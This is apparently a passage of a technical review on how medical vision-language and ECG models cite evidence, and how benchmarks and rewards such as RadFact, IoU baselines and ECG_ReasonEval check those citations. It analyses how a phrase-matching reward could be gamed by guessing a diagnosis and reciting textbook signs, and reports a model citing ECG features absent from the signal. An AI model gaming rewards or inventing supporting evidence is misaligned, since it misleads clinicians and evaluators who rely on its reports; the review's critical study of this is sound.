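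Suppose step 2 of a reference text says, "A prolonged PR interval of 240 ms confirms first-degree AV block." DeepSeek extracts "prolonged PR interval" and "first-degree AV block". Three invented answers would score as follows.

| Answer in step 2 | Measured the interval? | Phrases found | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prolonged PR interval is the hallmark of first-degree AV block. | No | 2 of 2 | 1 |
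| The PR interval is prolonged at 238 ms, so this is first-degree atrioventricular block. | Yes | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| There is no prolonged PR interval and no first-degree AV block. | No | 2 of 2 | 1 |

The first model guesses the diagnosis, perhaps from a slow heart rate, and repeats a textbook sentence, but it gets full marks. The second measures the interval to within 2 milliseconds but scores zero because its answer uses a different word order and spells out an abbreviation. The third also gets full marks, even though it reports the finding as absent.

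Several parts of the design make this less likely. The third model would lose points for its diagnosis if its final answer also left out the block, and so would a model that recited the hallmark of the wrong disease. The phrases have to appear in the right step. DeepSeek is not supposed to extract bare terms such as "ST segments", so just naming a part of the ECG earns no points. The second model's problem should also be rare, because ECG-R1 has already learned the wording of the reference texts from 30,000 examples. The reinforcement learning is also short, at one pass through 3,948 examples.

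But a model can meet all of these conditions by guessing the right diagnosis and reciting the right phrase in the right step. No part of the reward compares a number with the signal. For example, DeepSeek also copies out the heart rate, but the reward formula has no term for it. The formula also has no penalty for extra phrases, so a model could mention the hallmarks of several diseases and be rewarded for whichever ones match.

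In practice, the reward mostly kept evidence in the answers. Without it, the answers grew shorter during reinforcement learning, and a score for citing the relevant leads with matching evidence fell from 5.53 to 4.72. The score rose to 5.81 with the reward. Diagnostic accuracy was almost the same either way (80.0% without the reward and 80.3% with it). DeepSeek also assigned these scores, by comparing the answers with the original reports.

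One of the paper's case studies looks like the first row of the table. The ECG's report includes a prolonged QT interval, but ECG-R1 gives a QTc of "approximately 440 ms" and labels it normal. That figure is the protocol's upper limit, and ECG-R1 gives it for another of the four patients too. Two cases can't settle whether the model is just repeating the limit, since many people have a QTc near 440 ms. But Jin and colleagues acknowledge that ECG-R1 has trouble estimating this interval, which they attribute to uneven numerical training data. They propose training future versions on the numbers directly.

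### Training a model to measure

Before training CAMEL to explain diagnoses, Velingker and colleagues trained it on about 30 million questions and answers based on measurements from a program called ECGDeli. Some questions ask for the QRS duration of the fourth beat, while others ask when a premature beat occurs or which lead has gone flat. A model can't answer many of these from general medical knowledge because the answers depend on the individual patient's recording.

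CAMEL then trained on about 420,000 conversations, nearly all written by Gemini 3 Flash under stricter rules than GPT-4o had for GEM. Every value had to match the supplied measurement exactly, including its unit, and calculations had to appear step by step. In one training conversation, the answer lists 13 intervals between heartbeats and gives a heart rate of 84 beats per minute, which matches the intervals' average of 718 milliseconds. Listing the intervals lets a reader check the arithmetic, but not whether the intervals themselves are correct.

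Two other rules have the opposite effect. Gemini had to present the interpretation as a human reading of the image, without mentioning software, and it could not cite statistics that contradicted the diagnosis. The second rule keeps the conversations coherent, but it gives CAMEL little chance to learn what to do when a measurement and a diagnosis disagree. In a sample report, CAMEL gives a PR interval of 227 milliseconds, which is above the normal limit of 200, then diagnoses a normal rhythm with an unrelated conduction problem and doesn't comment on the interval. The reference report describes the PR interval as at the upper limit, so CAMEL's value is probably too high. Even so, a doctor would want to know why the model cited an abnormal value and ignored it.

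In Velingker and colleagues' own test of measured values, CAMEL's typical error was about a third of GEM's (109 against 304, pooling milliseconds with other units). The test gave CAMEL an advantage because the correct answers came from ECGDeli, the program also used for CAMEL's training questions, whereas GEM was trained with FeatureDB.

### Choosing segments before answering

OpenTSLM (Langer and colleagues, 2025) also joins a signal encoder to a language model, but it isn't limited to ECGs. Messica and colleagues object that models of this type take in the whole recording at once and must answer from that fixed view. The answer can refer to any part of the signal, but the design doesn't show which part the answer depended on.

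ARTIST uses one language model in two roles, a controller and a reasoner. The controller reads the question and the whole signal and picks a segment, defined by its start and end. The reasoner receives only the question and the segments chosen so far, and proposes an answer. The controller then either accepts the answer or adds another segment. The segments chosen along the way serve as the citation, and the reasoner can't use any other part of the signal.

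To train the controller, Messica and colleagues run the reasoner several times on the same segments and reward the controller for the share of correct answers. With a single run, the controller would sometimes be rewarded for useless segments because the reasoner guessed correctly. When they rewarded single runs, accuracy on the ECG questions dropped from 69.8% to 52.5%, close to guessing. Repeated runs can't correct for questions whose wording reveals the answer, because the reasoner will be right every time, whatever the segments. But training compares several sets of segments for the same question, so these sets would all earn about the same reward and the controller would learn little from them.

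A segment chosen by ARTIST is stronger evidence of reliance than a value in GEM's text, but the choice could itself carry information about the answer, because ARTIST's controller has seen the whole signal and the two roles train together. RadCarve has the same gap, since its planner sees the whole X-ray. ARTIST's controller can also select the entire series, as in one published example where its first segment covers all 365 points, and such a citation doesn't narrow down the evidence. ARTIST typically uses 30% to 70% of a series. It handles only one series at a time, so it can't choose between the leads of an ECG.

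### Evidence or the style of evidence

A language model given the diagnosis can write a plausible case for it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek had the report when they wrote the explanations used to train GEM and ECG-R1, so these models may have learned to imitate how cardiologists cite evidence without learning to find it. Han and colleagues warn that a model trained on automatically generated responses may learn superficial regularities of text instead of reliable reasoning about physiology. ECG-R1's identical opening sentences fit that description.

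The builders reply that measured features anchor the explanations. Lan and colleagues support this with a text from PULSE's training data that a language model derived mainly from the report. The text explains a left axis deviation (a shift in the heart's electrical direction) by a negative QRS complex in lead I and a positive one in lead II, but these directions are reversed. GPT-4o, given measurements, correctly described negative complexes in lead II and the other lower leads. Jin and colleagues trained the same model on both sets of texts for the same ECGs, and their protocol texts raised diagnostic accuracy from 74.3% to 79.3%. A score for citing specific ECG features rose more, from 66.2 to 79.9.

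The scores may be biased because DeepSeek both wrote the protocol texts and graded the results. When another language model, GLM-5, graded the finished models, it still scored ECG-R1 higher than GEM on most measures, but it scored GEM slightly higher on whether the cited leads supported the diagnosis (4.87 against 4.66). Four cardiologists who rated 100 cases found fewer factual errors in ECG-R1's interpretations than in GEM's, with average marks of 4.34 and 3.89 out of 5.

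The reply is a good defence of the training texts, which are probably more accurate with measurements than without, but it is less convincing for the trained models because they no longer receive those measurements after training. GEM and ECG-R1 can cite a correct interval only if they have learned to estimate it, and neither had the separate training in measurement that CAMEL had. Where the hospital has the signal and not just a printout, developers could run FeatureDB for each new patient and give the model the results. The cited values would then be real measurements, although the model could still reach its diagnosis without using them.

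## How a cited image region is scored

When a model draws a box on an X-ray, researchers compare it with the box an expert drew for the same finding. The arithmetic is simple, but small differences in the scoring rules change the result a lot. A score can also seem good even if a program that ignores the image would do nearly as well.

### Counting shared pixels

Besides IoU, researchers use two scores that divide the area shared by the two boxes by the area of just one of them:

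- pixel precision = shared area ÷ area of the model's box
- pixel recall = shared area ÷ area of the reference box

Suppose both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and the model's box is 50 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000 between them, so precision and recall are both 0.5 and the IoU is 0.33. Many studies count a box as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.5, so this box fails even though it covers half of the target. To pass, two boxes of equal size must overlap by at least two-thirds of each box's area.

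IoU also doesn't distinguish a box that is too large from one that is too small. For a small effusion at the base of the left lung, a box around the whole lung has perfect recall but low precision, while a tiny box inside the effusion has perfect precision but low recall. Their IoU may be equally low, but a doctor can find the fluid immediately with the tiny box and would still have to search most of the lung with the large one.

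A fixed threshold penalizes small lesions most. If a model places the 280-pixel-wide box from the earlier effusion example 10 pixels too far to one side, the IoU is 0.93. The same error on a nodule 20 pixels wide lowers the IoU to 0.33. MAIRA-2 can't entirely avoid such errors, because its grid has steps of about 10 pixels on an image of that size.

Diffuse disease may have no reference box, as in PadChest-GR, so a model's box has nothing to match. Readers who see the same scattered disease can still draw boxes with a low IoU. If one reader draws a single 200-by-200-pixel box and another draws four 50-by-50-pixel boxes around the dense patches inside it, their IoU is 0.25. Rectangles also fit some shapes poorly. Coelho de Castro and colleagues point out that the boxes for feeding tubes and pacemaker wires are large because they enclose the full length of the device, so most of a perfect box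 may show something other than the device.

The median IoU between radiologists in PadChest-GR is 0.53, so a large share of the second readers' annotations, perhaps nearly half, would fail the 0.5 threshold. Zhang and colleagues add that scoring one box per sentence doesn't suit real reports, since more than half of the sentences in PadChest-GR have either no box or several. For MedGrounder, they check whether the model draws no box for a sentence such as "no pneumothorax", and whether it finds every correct box without adding extras. They also use looser scores that tolerate differences in where readers draw the edges.

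Scores also depend heavily on the test images. *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a mean IoU of 43.5% for MAIRA-2 on data similar to its training data and 14.1% on data from other sources.

### RadFact

IoU takes the sentence for granted. A model that writes its own report can draw a perfect box around something it has misdescribed, so researchers need to score the text and the box together. The *MAIRA-2* paper introduced a method for this called RadFact, which has three steps:

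1. Split both reports, the model's and the reference, into sentences that each describe at most one finding.
2. Have a language model (Llama 3 70B) judge whether one report entails each sentence of the other, meaning that the sentence must be true if that report is. The language model also lists the sentences that support its verdict. It does this in both directions.
3. For each entailed sentence that has boxes, compare them with the boxes of the supporting sentences. The sentence passes if at least half of its boxed pixels lie inside those boxes.

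For example, "There is persistent consolidation in the left lung base" entails "Left basilar consolidation is present". The reverse doesn't hold, because "persistent" adds a claim about the past. A sentence about effusions on both sides may need two supporting sentences, one for each side, and RadFact then combines their boxes.

Checking the model's sentences against the reference gives three precision scores:

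- logical precision = entailed sentences ÷ all sentences
- grounding precision = boxed sentences that pass both checks ÷ boxed sentences that are entailed
- spatial precision = boxed sentences that pass both checks ÷ all boxed sentences

Swapping the two reports gives the recall scores. Only the grounding scores exclude incorrect sentences. In the paper's worked example, a model writes five sentences and the reference entails three, so logical precision is 60%. Three of the five sentences have boxes. The reference entails two of those three, but only one of the two also has acceptable boxes. Grounding precision is therefore one out of two (50%), and spatial precision is one out of three (33%).

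MAIRA-2's scores below are percentages. GR-Bench is the part of the private US collection whose annotators followed the published guidelines.

| Score | PadChest-GR precision | PadChest-GR recall | GR-Bench precision | GR-Bench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 56.0 | 51.4 | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| Grounding | 80.2 | 76.6 | 68.8 | 90.6 |
| Spatial | 37.1 | 23.8 | 33.5 | 34.2 |

The grounding precision of 80.2% on PadChest-GR leaves out every box attached to a wrong sentence. Dividing spatial precision by grounding precision gives the share of boxed sentences whose text was right, about 46%. The same division for recall gives the share of radiologist-boxed findings that MAIRA-2's reports covered, about 31%. On GR-Bench the two figures are about 49% and 38%, well below the logical scores of over 70%. The logical scores also include sentences without boxes, such as "no pneumothorax", which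 are easier to get right.

A conditional score can rise even as a model gets worse. When Bannur and colleagues trained an earlier version of MAIRA-2 without ordinary reports, a smaller share of its sentences on GR-Bench were correct (logical precision fell from 73.5% to 68.9%), but it boxed a larger share of the correct ones well (grounding precision rose from 68.2% to 74.3%).

RadFact's rule for boxes is more lenient than the usual IoU threshold. The two boxes offset by 50 pixels would pass, because exactly half of the model's box lies inside the reference. Both precision and recall are needed, because a tiny box inside the reference passes the precision check and a huge box around the reference passes the recall check. On GR-Bench, MAIRA-2's grounding recall is much higher than its precision. This suggests that its boxes are often too large, perhaps because most of its grounded training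 reports followed the guidelines that led to larger boxes.

To score the boxes alone, Bannur and colleagues also gave MAIRA-2 the reference report up to a given sentence and had it complete only the boxes. On PadChest-GR, pixel precision was 63.5% and recall was 66.9%.

The text check also has weaknesses. In the paper's test, Llama 3 judged entailment correctly 92.0% of the time. The check is all or nothing, so a model that reports a pneumothorax but misses that it has improved gets no credit for that finding. It also gives trivial and dangerous errors the same weight. Bannur and colleagues told the language model to leave out clinical interpretation when it split ordinary reports into sentences, which removed over 96% of the mentions of pneumonia. RadFact may also be too strict. A radiologist who reviewed 20 of MAIRA-2's GR-Bench reports accepted 123 of 135 sentences (91%) without changes,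 though this was one person's judgement of a small sample.

### The centre-box baseline

A localisation score means little without knowing what a program could score without examining the image. Organs and many abnormalities have usual positions, so a box in a fixed position will sometimes overlap the target. Scores for written reports have the same problem. In *RadMatch* (2026), a fixed report describing a normal chest had an error score of 0.381 on one collection of X-rays, statistically no different from MAIRA-2's 0.369. MAIRA-2 clearly beat the fixed report on two other collections. A human score is also a useful comparison, and *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) compares multimodal models with both the human benchmark and the older network from CheXlocalize.

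Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a fixed box in the centre of the image as their baseline in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (VQA stands for visual question answering). They derived 418 requests, such as "Locate the liver", from SLAKE, a public set of radiology images with boxes. They ran the GPT and Gemini models in July 2026.

| Model | Boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
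| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned with boxes | 40.2% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.9% | 0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 18.2% | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.9% | 0.16 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 4.3% | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.1% | 0.11 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3.6% | 0.11 |
| **Fixed centre box** | **2.6%** | **0.10** |
| Grounding DINO (general object detector) | 0.7% | 0.08 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 2.6% | 0.07 |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 0.0% | 0.05 |

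The paper concludes that no off-the-shelf model meaningfully beats the centre box. This is fair for most of the models tested, but it slightly understates the results of GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3-Flash, which reached an IoU of 0.5 about seven times as often as the centre box did. Still, more than four in five of their boxes fell short of that threshold. The leading general models returned a readable box for at least 99% of requests, so formatting doesn't explain their failures. None of the models tested is among the strongest of late 2026.

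Models generally scored much higher on larger targets. GPT-5.5's mean IoU was 0.056 on the smallest quarter of the targets and 0.438 on the largest. When asked to locate a small lesion, models often drew a box around the whole organ. Gemini-3-Flash instead scored best on medium-sized targets.

Some models also confused left and right. When a request named a side, such as "left kidney", GPT-5.1 put the box in the wrong half of the image 75% of the time, Gemini-3-Flash 32% of the time and GPT-5.5 never. Choosing a side at random would be wrong about half the time, so GPT-5.1 was probably making a systematic error, such as confusing the patient's left with the left of the image.

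#### Training a model to draw boxes

Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three ways, starting from the same 7,765 questions and answers. The version trained only on answers improved from 64.6% to 77.1% on SLAKE questions with short, fixed answers. Comparing models by their answers alone would have missed that this version no longer produced a readable box for any of the 418 requests and instead replied in words, such as "Left Lung".

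The second version also trained on requests for boxes, but with the boxes shuffled among the examples. It returned a box every time, with a mean IoU of 0.021, so it had learned the format but nothing useful about location. The third version trained on the correct boxes, which made up about 15% of its examples. It reached a mean IoU of 0.39 and scored 78.4% on the same SLAKE questions. Nearly half of the test images had also appeared in its training data, but its mean IoU on the rest was 0.36.

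The fine-tuned model had an advantage over the others because it was trained on SLAKE's boxes and could learn how SLAKE's annotators drew them. It could also have learned where each organ usually lies. A program that always put the liver box at the average liver position in the training images would probably beat the centre box too, without using the image. The shuffled boxes can't rule this out, because shuffling removed the link between an organ and its usual position as well as the link between the box and the image. A baseline with an average box for each organ would be a better test.

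#### What happened to the answers

In this experiment, models mostly gave worse answers when they had to choose a region first. Each model drew a box, received only the part of the image inside it and then answered the question. On SLAKE questions with short, fixed answers, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.5, from 75.1% to 63.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and from 70.0% to 61.6% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, but rose slightly for GPT-5.1, from 58.1% to 59.3%. All four models did worse on open questions.

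Poor boxes were only part of the reason. Chen and colleagues replaced them with SLAKE's own boxes for the 589 questions about anatomy, and all four models still did worse than with the full image. GPT-5.5 lost 18.0 percentage points and GPT-5.1 lost 0.9. The models probably did worse because the crop removed context, such as neighbouring organs or clues to which side of the body was in view. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate this from other effects of cropping, such as presenting the model with an unusual kind of image. No human raters checked their automatic scoring of the answers.

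So the title's claim that grounding hurts is about cropping. The experiment does not show whether a model does worse when it draws a box and keeps the full image. Location information improved the reports in the PadChest-GR experiments by Aas-Alas and colleagues, where the model had both the full image and a mask of the marked regions.

### Tests that ask for regions along the way

Another approach breaks a diagnosis into steps and checks the region at one of them. *CXReasonBench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind, built from CheXStruct, the measuring program that CXReasonAgent later used. It has 18,988 questions about 1,200 cases, 100 for each of the twelve measuring tasks.

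A case might begin with the question of whether the heart is enlarged. If the model answers yes or no, it must choose the criterion it used, such as the ratio of heart width to chest width. It then sees copies of the X-ray with different structures highlighted and selects the ones the criterion requires. It works out the ratio, chooses the range that contains it, and then answers the original question again. One wrong answer ends the case. For some tasks without a standard criterion, the test supplies one. In some rounds the correct option is missing at first, and the model has to ask for new options instead of choosing a wrong one.

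Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best of the twelve models, completed all the steps in 17.0% of cases, after an adjustment for the number of attempts. GPT-4.1 completed 8.3% and most of the open models less than 3%. Gemini-2.5-Pro's success at selecting structures ranged from 89% for the lungs to 47% for a task that combined the diaphragm, the ribs and an imaginary line through the middle of the collarbone. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

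A model that answers "I don't know" gets a guided version of the case, with landmarks and coordinates marked on the image and an explanation of the calculation. Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 55.8% of the guided cases, but none of the follow-up cases, where it had to apply the method to a new patient without the markings. The follow-up cases were ones the model had already failed or declined to answer, so they were harder than a random sample.

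Lee and colleagues reason that a model that used the ratio for its first answer should be able to pick out the heart and the chest. Failing this step is therefore a warning sign, but passing it is weaker evidence because the question comes after the diagnosis. The model could have guessed that the heart is enlarged and found the heart only when asked. A more direct check of how the model decided is whether the value it calculated, which it has to state at the end, falls within the range it chose earlier. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, this happened only 68.4% of the time. Most models were more consistent in the guided version, which suggests to Lee and colleagues that without help they estimate by eye instead of calculating.

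#### Judging and correcting an outline

CheXStruct's organ outlines can't show pneumonia or an effusion. *CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses outlines of the abnormalities instead. It has 10,400 questions about 2,100 X-rays and covers seven conditions, including pneumonia, effusion and an enlarged heart. A segmentation model drew the outlines, and six medical experts kept only those that followed the edges precisely. For some cases, a program then pushed part of the outline outwards or inwards to create a realistic error.

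The model first predicts whether the abnormality is present. It is then given an outline on the X-ray and assesses whether the outline needs major revision. If it does, the model selects which of up to eight coloured points to use to expand or shrink the outline, then picks the corrected version from four candidates. In the last stage, it receives the correct outline and answers questions about the abnormality's extent, location, severity and balance between the two lungs. Cases of an enlarged heart skip this stage.

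Choi and colleagues tested 14 models, the newest from early 2026. In the strict version of the test, an error at one stage also counts as a failure at every later stage.

| Stage | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the abnormality | Qwen3.6-27B | 92.2% |
| Judging the outline | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 53.5% |
| Correcting the outline | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8.1% |
| Describing the abnormality | GPT-5.4 | 13.4% |

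Several models score about the same as or lower than a program that always gives the same answer. Two-thirds of the X-rays contain the abnormality, so always answering "yes" scores 66.7% at detection. MedGemma-1.5-4B scored 66.8% and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B 66.3%. On the outlines, always answering "yes" to both of the first two questions would score 50%. MedGemma-1.5-4B, which does roughly that, scored 49.3%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 46.4%. When the question is where to shrink an outline, always answering "none" is right 49.1% of the time, and only Gemini-3.1-Pro did better (57.0%).

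In a second version, Choi and colleagues replaced each wrong answer with the right one before the next question, so that early errors didn't affect later stages. Gemini-3.1-Pro's score for describing the abnormality rose from 11.7% to 35.3%, but its score for correcting the outline rose only to 10.9%. Correcting an outline requires three right answers in a row, and choosing the points was the hard part. GPT-5.4 picked the right final outline from four candidates 69.9% of the time, though it had already been given the correct points. At every stage after detection, the medical models did no better than the general ones and usually did worse.

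A model can therefore be very good at detecting an abnormality and close to chance at judging whether an outline fits it. Some of the low scores may be due to the unusual format, since radiologists' reports don't involve coloured points. The Qwen models also ran without extended reasoning because it would have taken too long.

### From overlap to reliance

If a model scores well above a suitable baseline on lesions of all sizes, and its boxes are attached to the correct sentences, the boxes probably mark regions that support its findings. A doctor who checks them will usually find the evidence there. The score doesn't show whether the model used that evidence to reach its findings.

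Chen and colleagues' cropping experiment suggests that models use more than the marked region, since they lost accuracy when they saw only that region. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes the opposite experiment, which covers the region that a radiologist marked and leaves the rest of the X-ray visible. In cases with a single marked box, covering the box changed 37.6% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers, 35.3% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's and 13.3% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. The other correct answers stayed the same, even though the models could no longer see the region that a perfect citation would have marked.

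## How cited waves, segments and values are checked against the signal

Researchers can often check a claim about a signal by recomputing it, whereas checking a box on an X-ray requires an expert's outline of the same abnormality. If a model reports a lactate of 4.1 mmol/L at hour 14.5, a program can look up the entry. If it reports a prolonged PR interval, a program can find the waves in the cited segment, measure the interval and compare it with the limit. Nobody has to mark the recording in advance, so the check works for new patients and for any explanation that makes measurable claims.

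Finding the waves is the hard part. The subtraction and comparison are exact, but the program first has to locate the start of a small bump on a noisy trace, and a mistake there can reverse the result of the check.

### Testing each claim with code

*How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of claim that explanations tend to mix. Its example is "The RR intervals are irregularly irregular, which implies Atrial Fibrillation". An RR interval is the time between the tall peaks of two successive heartbeats. The paper uses "perception" for claims about the patient's signal, here that the intervals vary without a pattern, and "deduction" for claims about medicine, here that such variation implies atrial fibrillation. Its system, ECG_ReasonEval, scores the two separately.

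To score perception, a language model (Claude Opus 4.5) writes a program for each explanation. It receives the explanation and a description of the data its code can use. These are the signal, with 5,000 samples per lead, and the output of a segmentation tool, a neural network that marks where each wave starts and ends. The check has three steps:

1. The language model lists every specific finding in the explanation, with the words that state it. It leaves out diagnoses, vague remarks and anything about pacemakers.
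2. It writes a function with one test per finding. For a heart rate above 100, the test takes the average rate in lead II and compares it with 100.
3. The function runs on the signal and returns true or false for each finding. If it crashes, the language model receives the error message and corrects the code.

The code therefore calculates the verdict from the waveform, which a language model comparing two texts can't do. Anyone who doubts a verdict can also read the code.

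Xu and colleagues evaluated the checker on 1,000 ECGs with cardiologists' notes, using a tenth to tune the system and the rest to test it. They assumed that the notes were right, so a good checker should confirm nearly everything in them. The checker confirmed 83.0% of the findings overall, at least half of the findings in 93.9% of the notes, and every finding in 66.9% of the notes. When they reversed the descriptions in the notes, changing "wide" to "narrow" or "elevation" to "depression", the share of notes that were fully confirmed fell to 12.4%.

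The 12.4% pass rate for reversed notes is informative only because the pass rate for real notes is high. A checker that rejected everything would get a perfect score on the reversed notes. When a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, wrote the code, only 2.7% of the reversed notes passed, but only 24.4% of the real ones passed too. The 12.4% also doesn't measure how often the checker accepts a single false finding, because one rejected finding fails the whole note.

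#### Why real notes failed

Physicians reviewed the failures among the notes used for tuning and traced 63% to the segmentation tool, which had put the edge of a wave in the wrong place. Even so, the share of notes that passed in full fell from 66.9% to 46.3% when the language model had to write its code without any tools.

In another 17% of the failures, the reviewing physicians all agreed that the code was right and the cardiologist's note was wrong. One note listed a short PR interval that looked normal to the reviewers. Another listed voltages high enough to suggest an enlarged left ventricle, but the reviewers disagreed. Xu and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use such a checker to find errors in their own records. That seems reasonable, but the evidence is limited. This set had only about 100 notes, and if a third of them failed, as in the test set, 17% of the failures is five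 or six notes. Some of the published cases are also matters of judgement. In one, the reviewers attributed "minor" abnormalities to interference or a normal variant.

Other failures came from missing context. A note may describe an ECG as "within normal limits", but those limits depend on the patient's age, which the checker didn't have.

### What the models' explanations contained

Xu and colleagues then checked explanations from four models. OpenTSLM and QoQ-Med received the signal through an encoder, Claude Opus 4.5 received it either as numbers or as a plot, and Gemini 3.1 Pro received it as a plot. In one task, the models named one of eight diagnoses on hospital ECGs. In the other three, they answered multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, rhythm and wave shape. The figures below are averages across the four tasks.

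| Model | Findings verified | Explanations verified in full | Deduction score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTSLM | 58% | 13% | 13% | 10% |
| QoQ-Med | 55% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, numbers | 59% | 4% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, plot | 56% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plot | 65% | 16% | 35% | 35% |

The share of model explanations verified in full is far below the cardiologists' 66.9%, but this measure favors short texts. If 83% of findings pass, independently of each other, a text with two findings passes in full 69% of the time and a text with five only 39% of the time. A model that writes more than a cardiologist will therefore score lower even if each statement is just as reliable. It is fairer to compare the share of single findings that pass, which is 83% for the cardiologists and 55% to 65% for the models. That gap is still large, especially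 as many findings, such as a regular rhythm, are true of most patients and easy to guess.

The paper concludes that models built for signals perceive well but lack medical knowledge, while general models have the knowledge but invent signal features. The averages support the claim about general models better than the claim about signal models. OpenTSLM and QoQ-Med, the models built for signals, had about the same share of findings verified as Claude. The evidence that they perceive well comes from one task each. On wave shape, 30% of OpenTSLM's explanations passed in full, and on rhythm, 25% of QoQ-Med's did, but neither model exceeded 9% on any other task. Gemini had the best average on every measure.

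#### The test of medical logic

To score deduction, Xu and colleagues built a database of diagnostic criteria from four public websites, including Wikipedia and an ECG teaching library. They remove the diagnosis from the model's explanation, convert the remaining text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and retrieve the five most similar entries. The deduction score in the table is the share of those entries that belong to the patient's true diagnosis. When physicians wrote their own criteria for each condition, the most similar entry belonged to the right condition about 80% of the time.

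A model can earn this score without reading the ECG, by guessing the right disease and listing its textbook signs. The phrase-matching reward that Jin and colleagues used to train ECG-R1 has the same weakness. Conversely, a model that mistakes one disease for another but argues flawlessly for the wrong one gets a low deduction score, because the score compares its argument with the true diagnosis instead of the model's own.

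The paper's best-known result is that perception had a correlation of only 0.18 with the accuracy of the final answer, while deduction had a correlation of 0.70. Xu and colleagues infer that a model can classify well without reading the signal correctly. But part of the 0.70 comes from the method itself, since deduction and accuracy both depend on the true diagnosis, and their columns in the table are nearly identical. The 0.18 is more informative, though errors in the checker would lower it. Counting every finding equally would also lower it, because an explanation can pass on five irrelevant findings and fail on the one that decides the diagnosis. None of the models classified very well, either, as the highest accuracy on any task was 39%.

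#### An infarction without its signs

In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a myocardial infarction (a heart attack) from an ECG plot. It cited "deep QS complexes", which are QRS complexes that point entirely downwards and can be a sign of dead heart muscle. The medical logic was sound, but the ECG had no such complexes.

Xu and colleagues believe that the model predicted the label first and then made up a justification, noting that its text gives the diagnosis before the reasons. They may be right, but the order of the text is weak evidence, because many doctors also write the conclusion first. The model could instead have misread the plot as showing QS complexes and based its diagnosis on them. The output fits both explanations, so the check shows that the citation lacked support but not what the model relied on.

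OpenTSLM made the opposite mistake in another case. It correctly reported inverted T waves but didn't report that, together with the tall QRS complexes in the same recording, they suggested an enlarged left ventricle.

The checker also can't penalise an omission like that one under perception, because it tests only what the explanation contains. A model that writes only "the rhythm is regular" gets full marks if that is true. To test whether a model can produce all the evidence for a diagnosis, researchers have to decide in advance what that evidence is.

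### Asking for the evidence step by step

*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* does this for 17 diagnoses, using a question format adapted from CXReasonBench. Its answer key comes from a measuring pipeline:

1. A neural network marks the P waves, QRS complexes and T waves in each lead.
2. A set of rules corrects the marks. They search for P waves that the network missed, allow one T wave per heartbeat, and keep a wave only if it appears at about the same time in at least four of the twelve leads.
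3. The pipeline measures durations, intervals, heights and shapes.
4. It converts the measurements into findings. If the PR interval exceeds 200 milliseconds in most beats, the finding is "prolonged PR interval".
5. A logic diagram for each diagnosis, which three specialists in internal medicine validated, combines the findings into a yes or no.

The benchmark contains about 6,400 cases from two public collections, PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG. Its developers kept an ECG only if the pipeline agreed with its recorded diagnosis. The three specialists examined 147 cases, one from each collection for each route through the logic diagrams, and the developers reviewed the rest under the specialists' supervision.

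Each case opens with a yes-or-no question about the diagnosis. Suppose it is complete left bundle branch block, in which the impulse reaches the left lower chamber late and the QRS complex widens. Whatever the model answers, it then goes through a loop of four steps for each finding that the diagnosis requires:

- **Criterion.** Which criterion should it evaluate? The first is the duration of the QRS complex.
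- **Finding.** Is the QRS duration prolonged on this ECG?
- **Grounding.** Where is the evidence? Depending on the finding, the model has to pick the leads that show it, the stretch of time that contains it, or the range that its measured value falls into, such as 130 to 140 milliseconds.
- **Decision.** Do the findings so far confirm the diagnosis, rule it out, or leave more to check?

If the QRS complex is wide, the loop repeats for the next criterion, deep downward waves in leads V1 and V2. One route to this diagnosis takes four loops. An average case has about eleven questions. The main score, completion, is the share of cases in which the model answers all of them correctly.

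#### Good diagnoses, broken chains

These are selected results on PTB-XL, in percent. The last column gives the accuracy of the final decision when the model receives all the correct earlier steps. The physicians, a general practitioner (A) and a specialist in internal medicine (B), answered a sample of 73 cases.

| | First diagnosis | Completion | Final decision, given the correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
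| ECG-R1 | 85.9 | 6.4 | 22.6 |
| GEM | 84.4 | 4.4 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.7 | 6.3 | 85.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 63.7 | 6.8 | 92.0 |
| Hulu-Med-32B (medical) | 57.1 | 2.9 | 99.3 |
| OpenTSLM | 54.2 | 0.7 | 37.1 |
| Random answers | 49.7 | 0.24 | 33.7 |
| Physician A | 86.3 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| Physician B | 86.3 | 71.2 | 89.0 |

ECG-R1 diagnosed about as well as the physicians but completed far fewer chains. The pattern held on MIMIC-IV-ECG, where the physicians completed 51.4% and 75.7% of a similar sample and no model completed more than 6.1% of the full set. ECG-R1 had an advantage on the first question because its training included ECGs from both collections. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and none is among the strongest of late 2026.

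Completion is a strict measure. A model that gets each of eleven consecutive questions right 90% of the time would complete only 31% of cases. A completion rate of 7% therefore doesn't mean that a model gets 93% of its evidence wrong, though the physicians' results show that the task is feasible.

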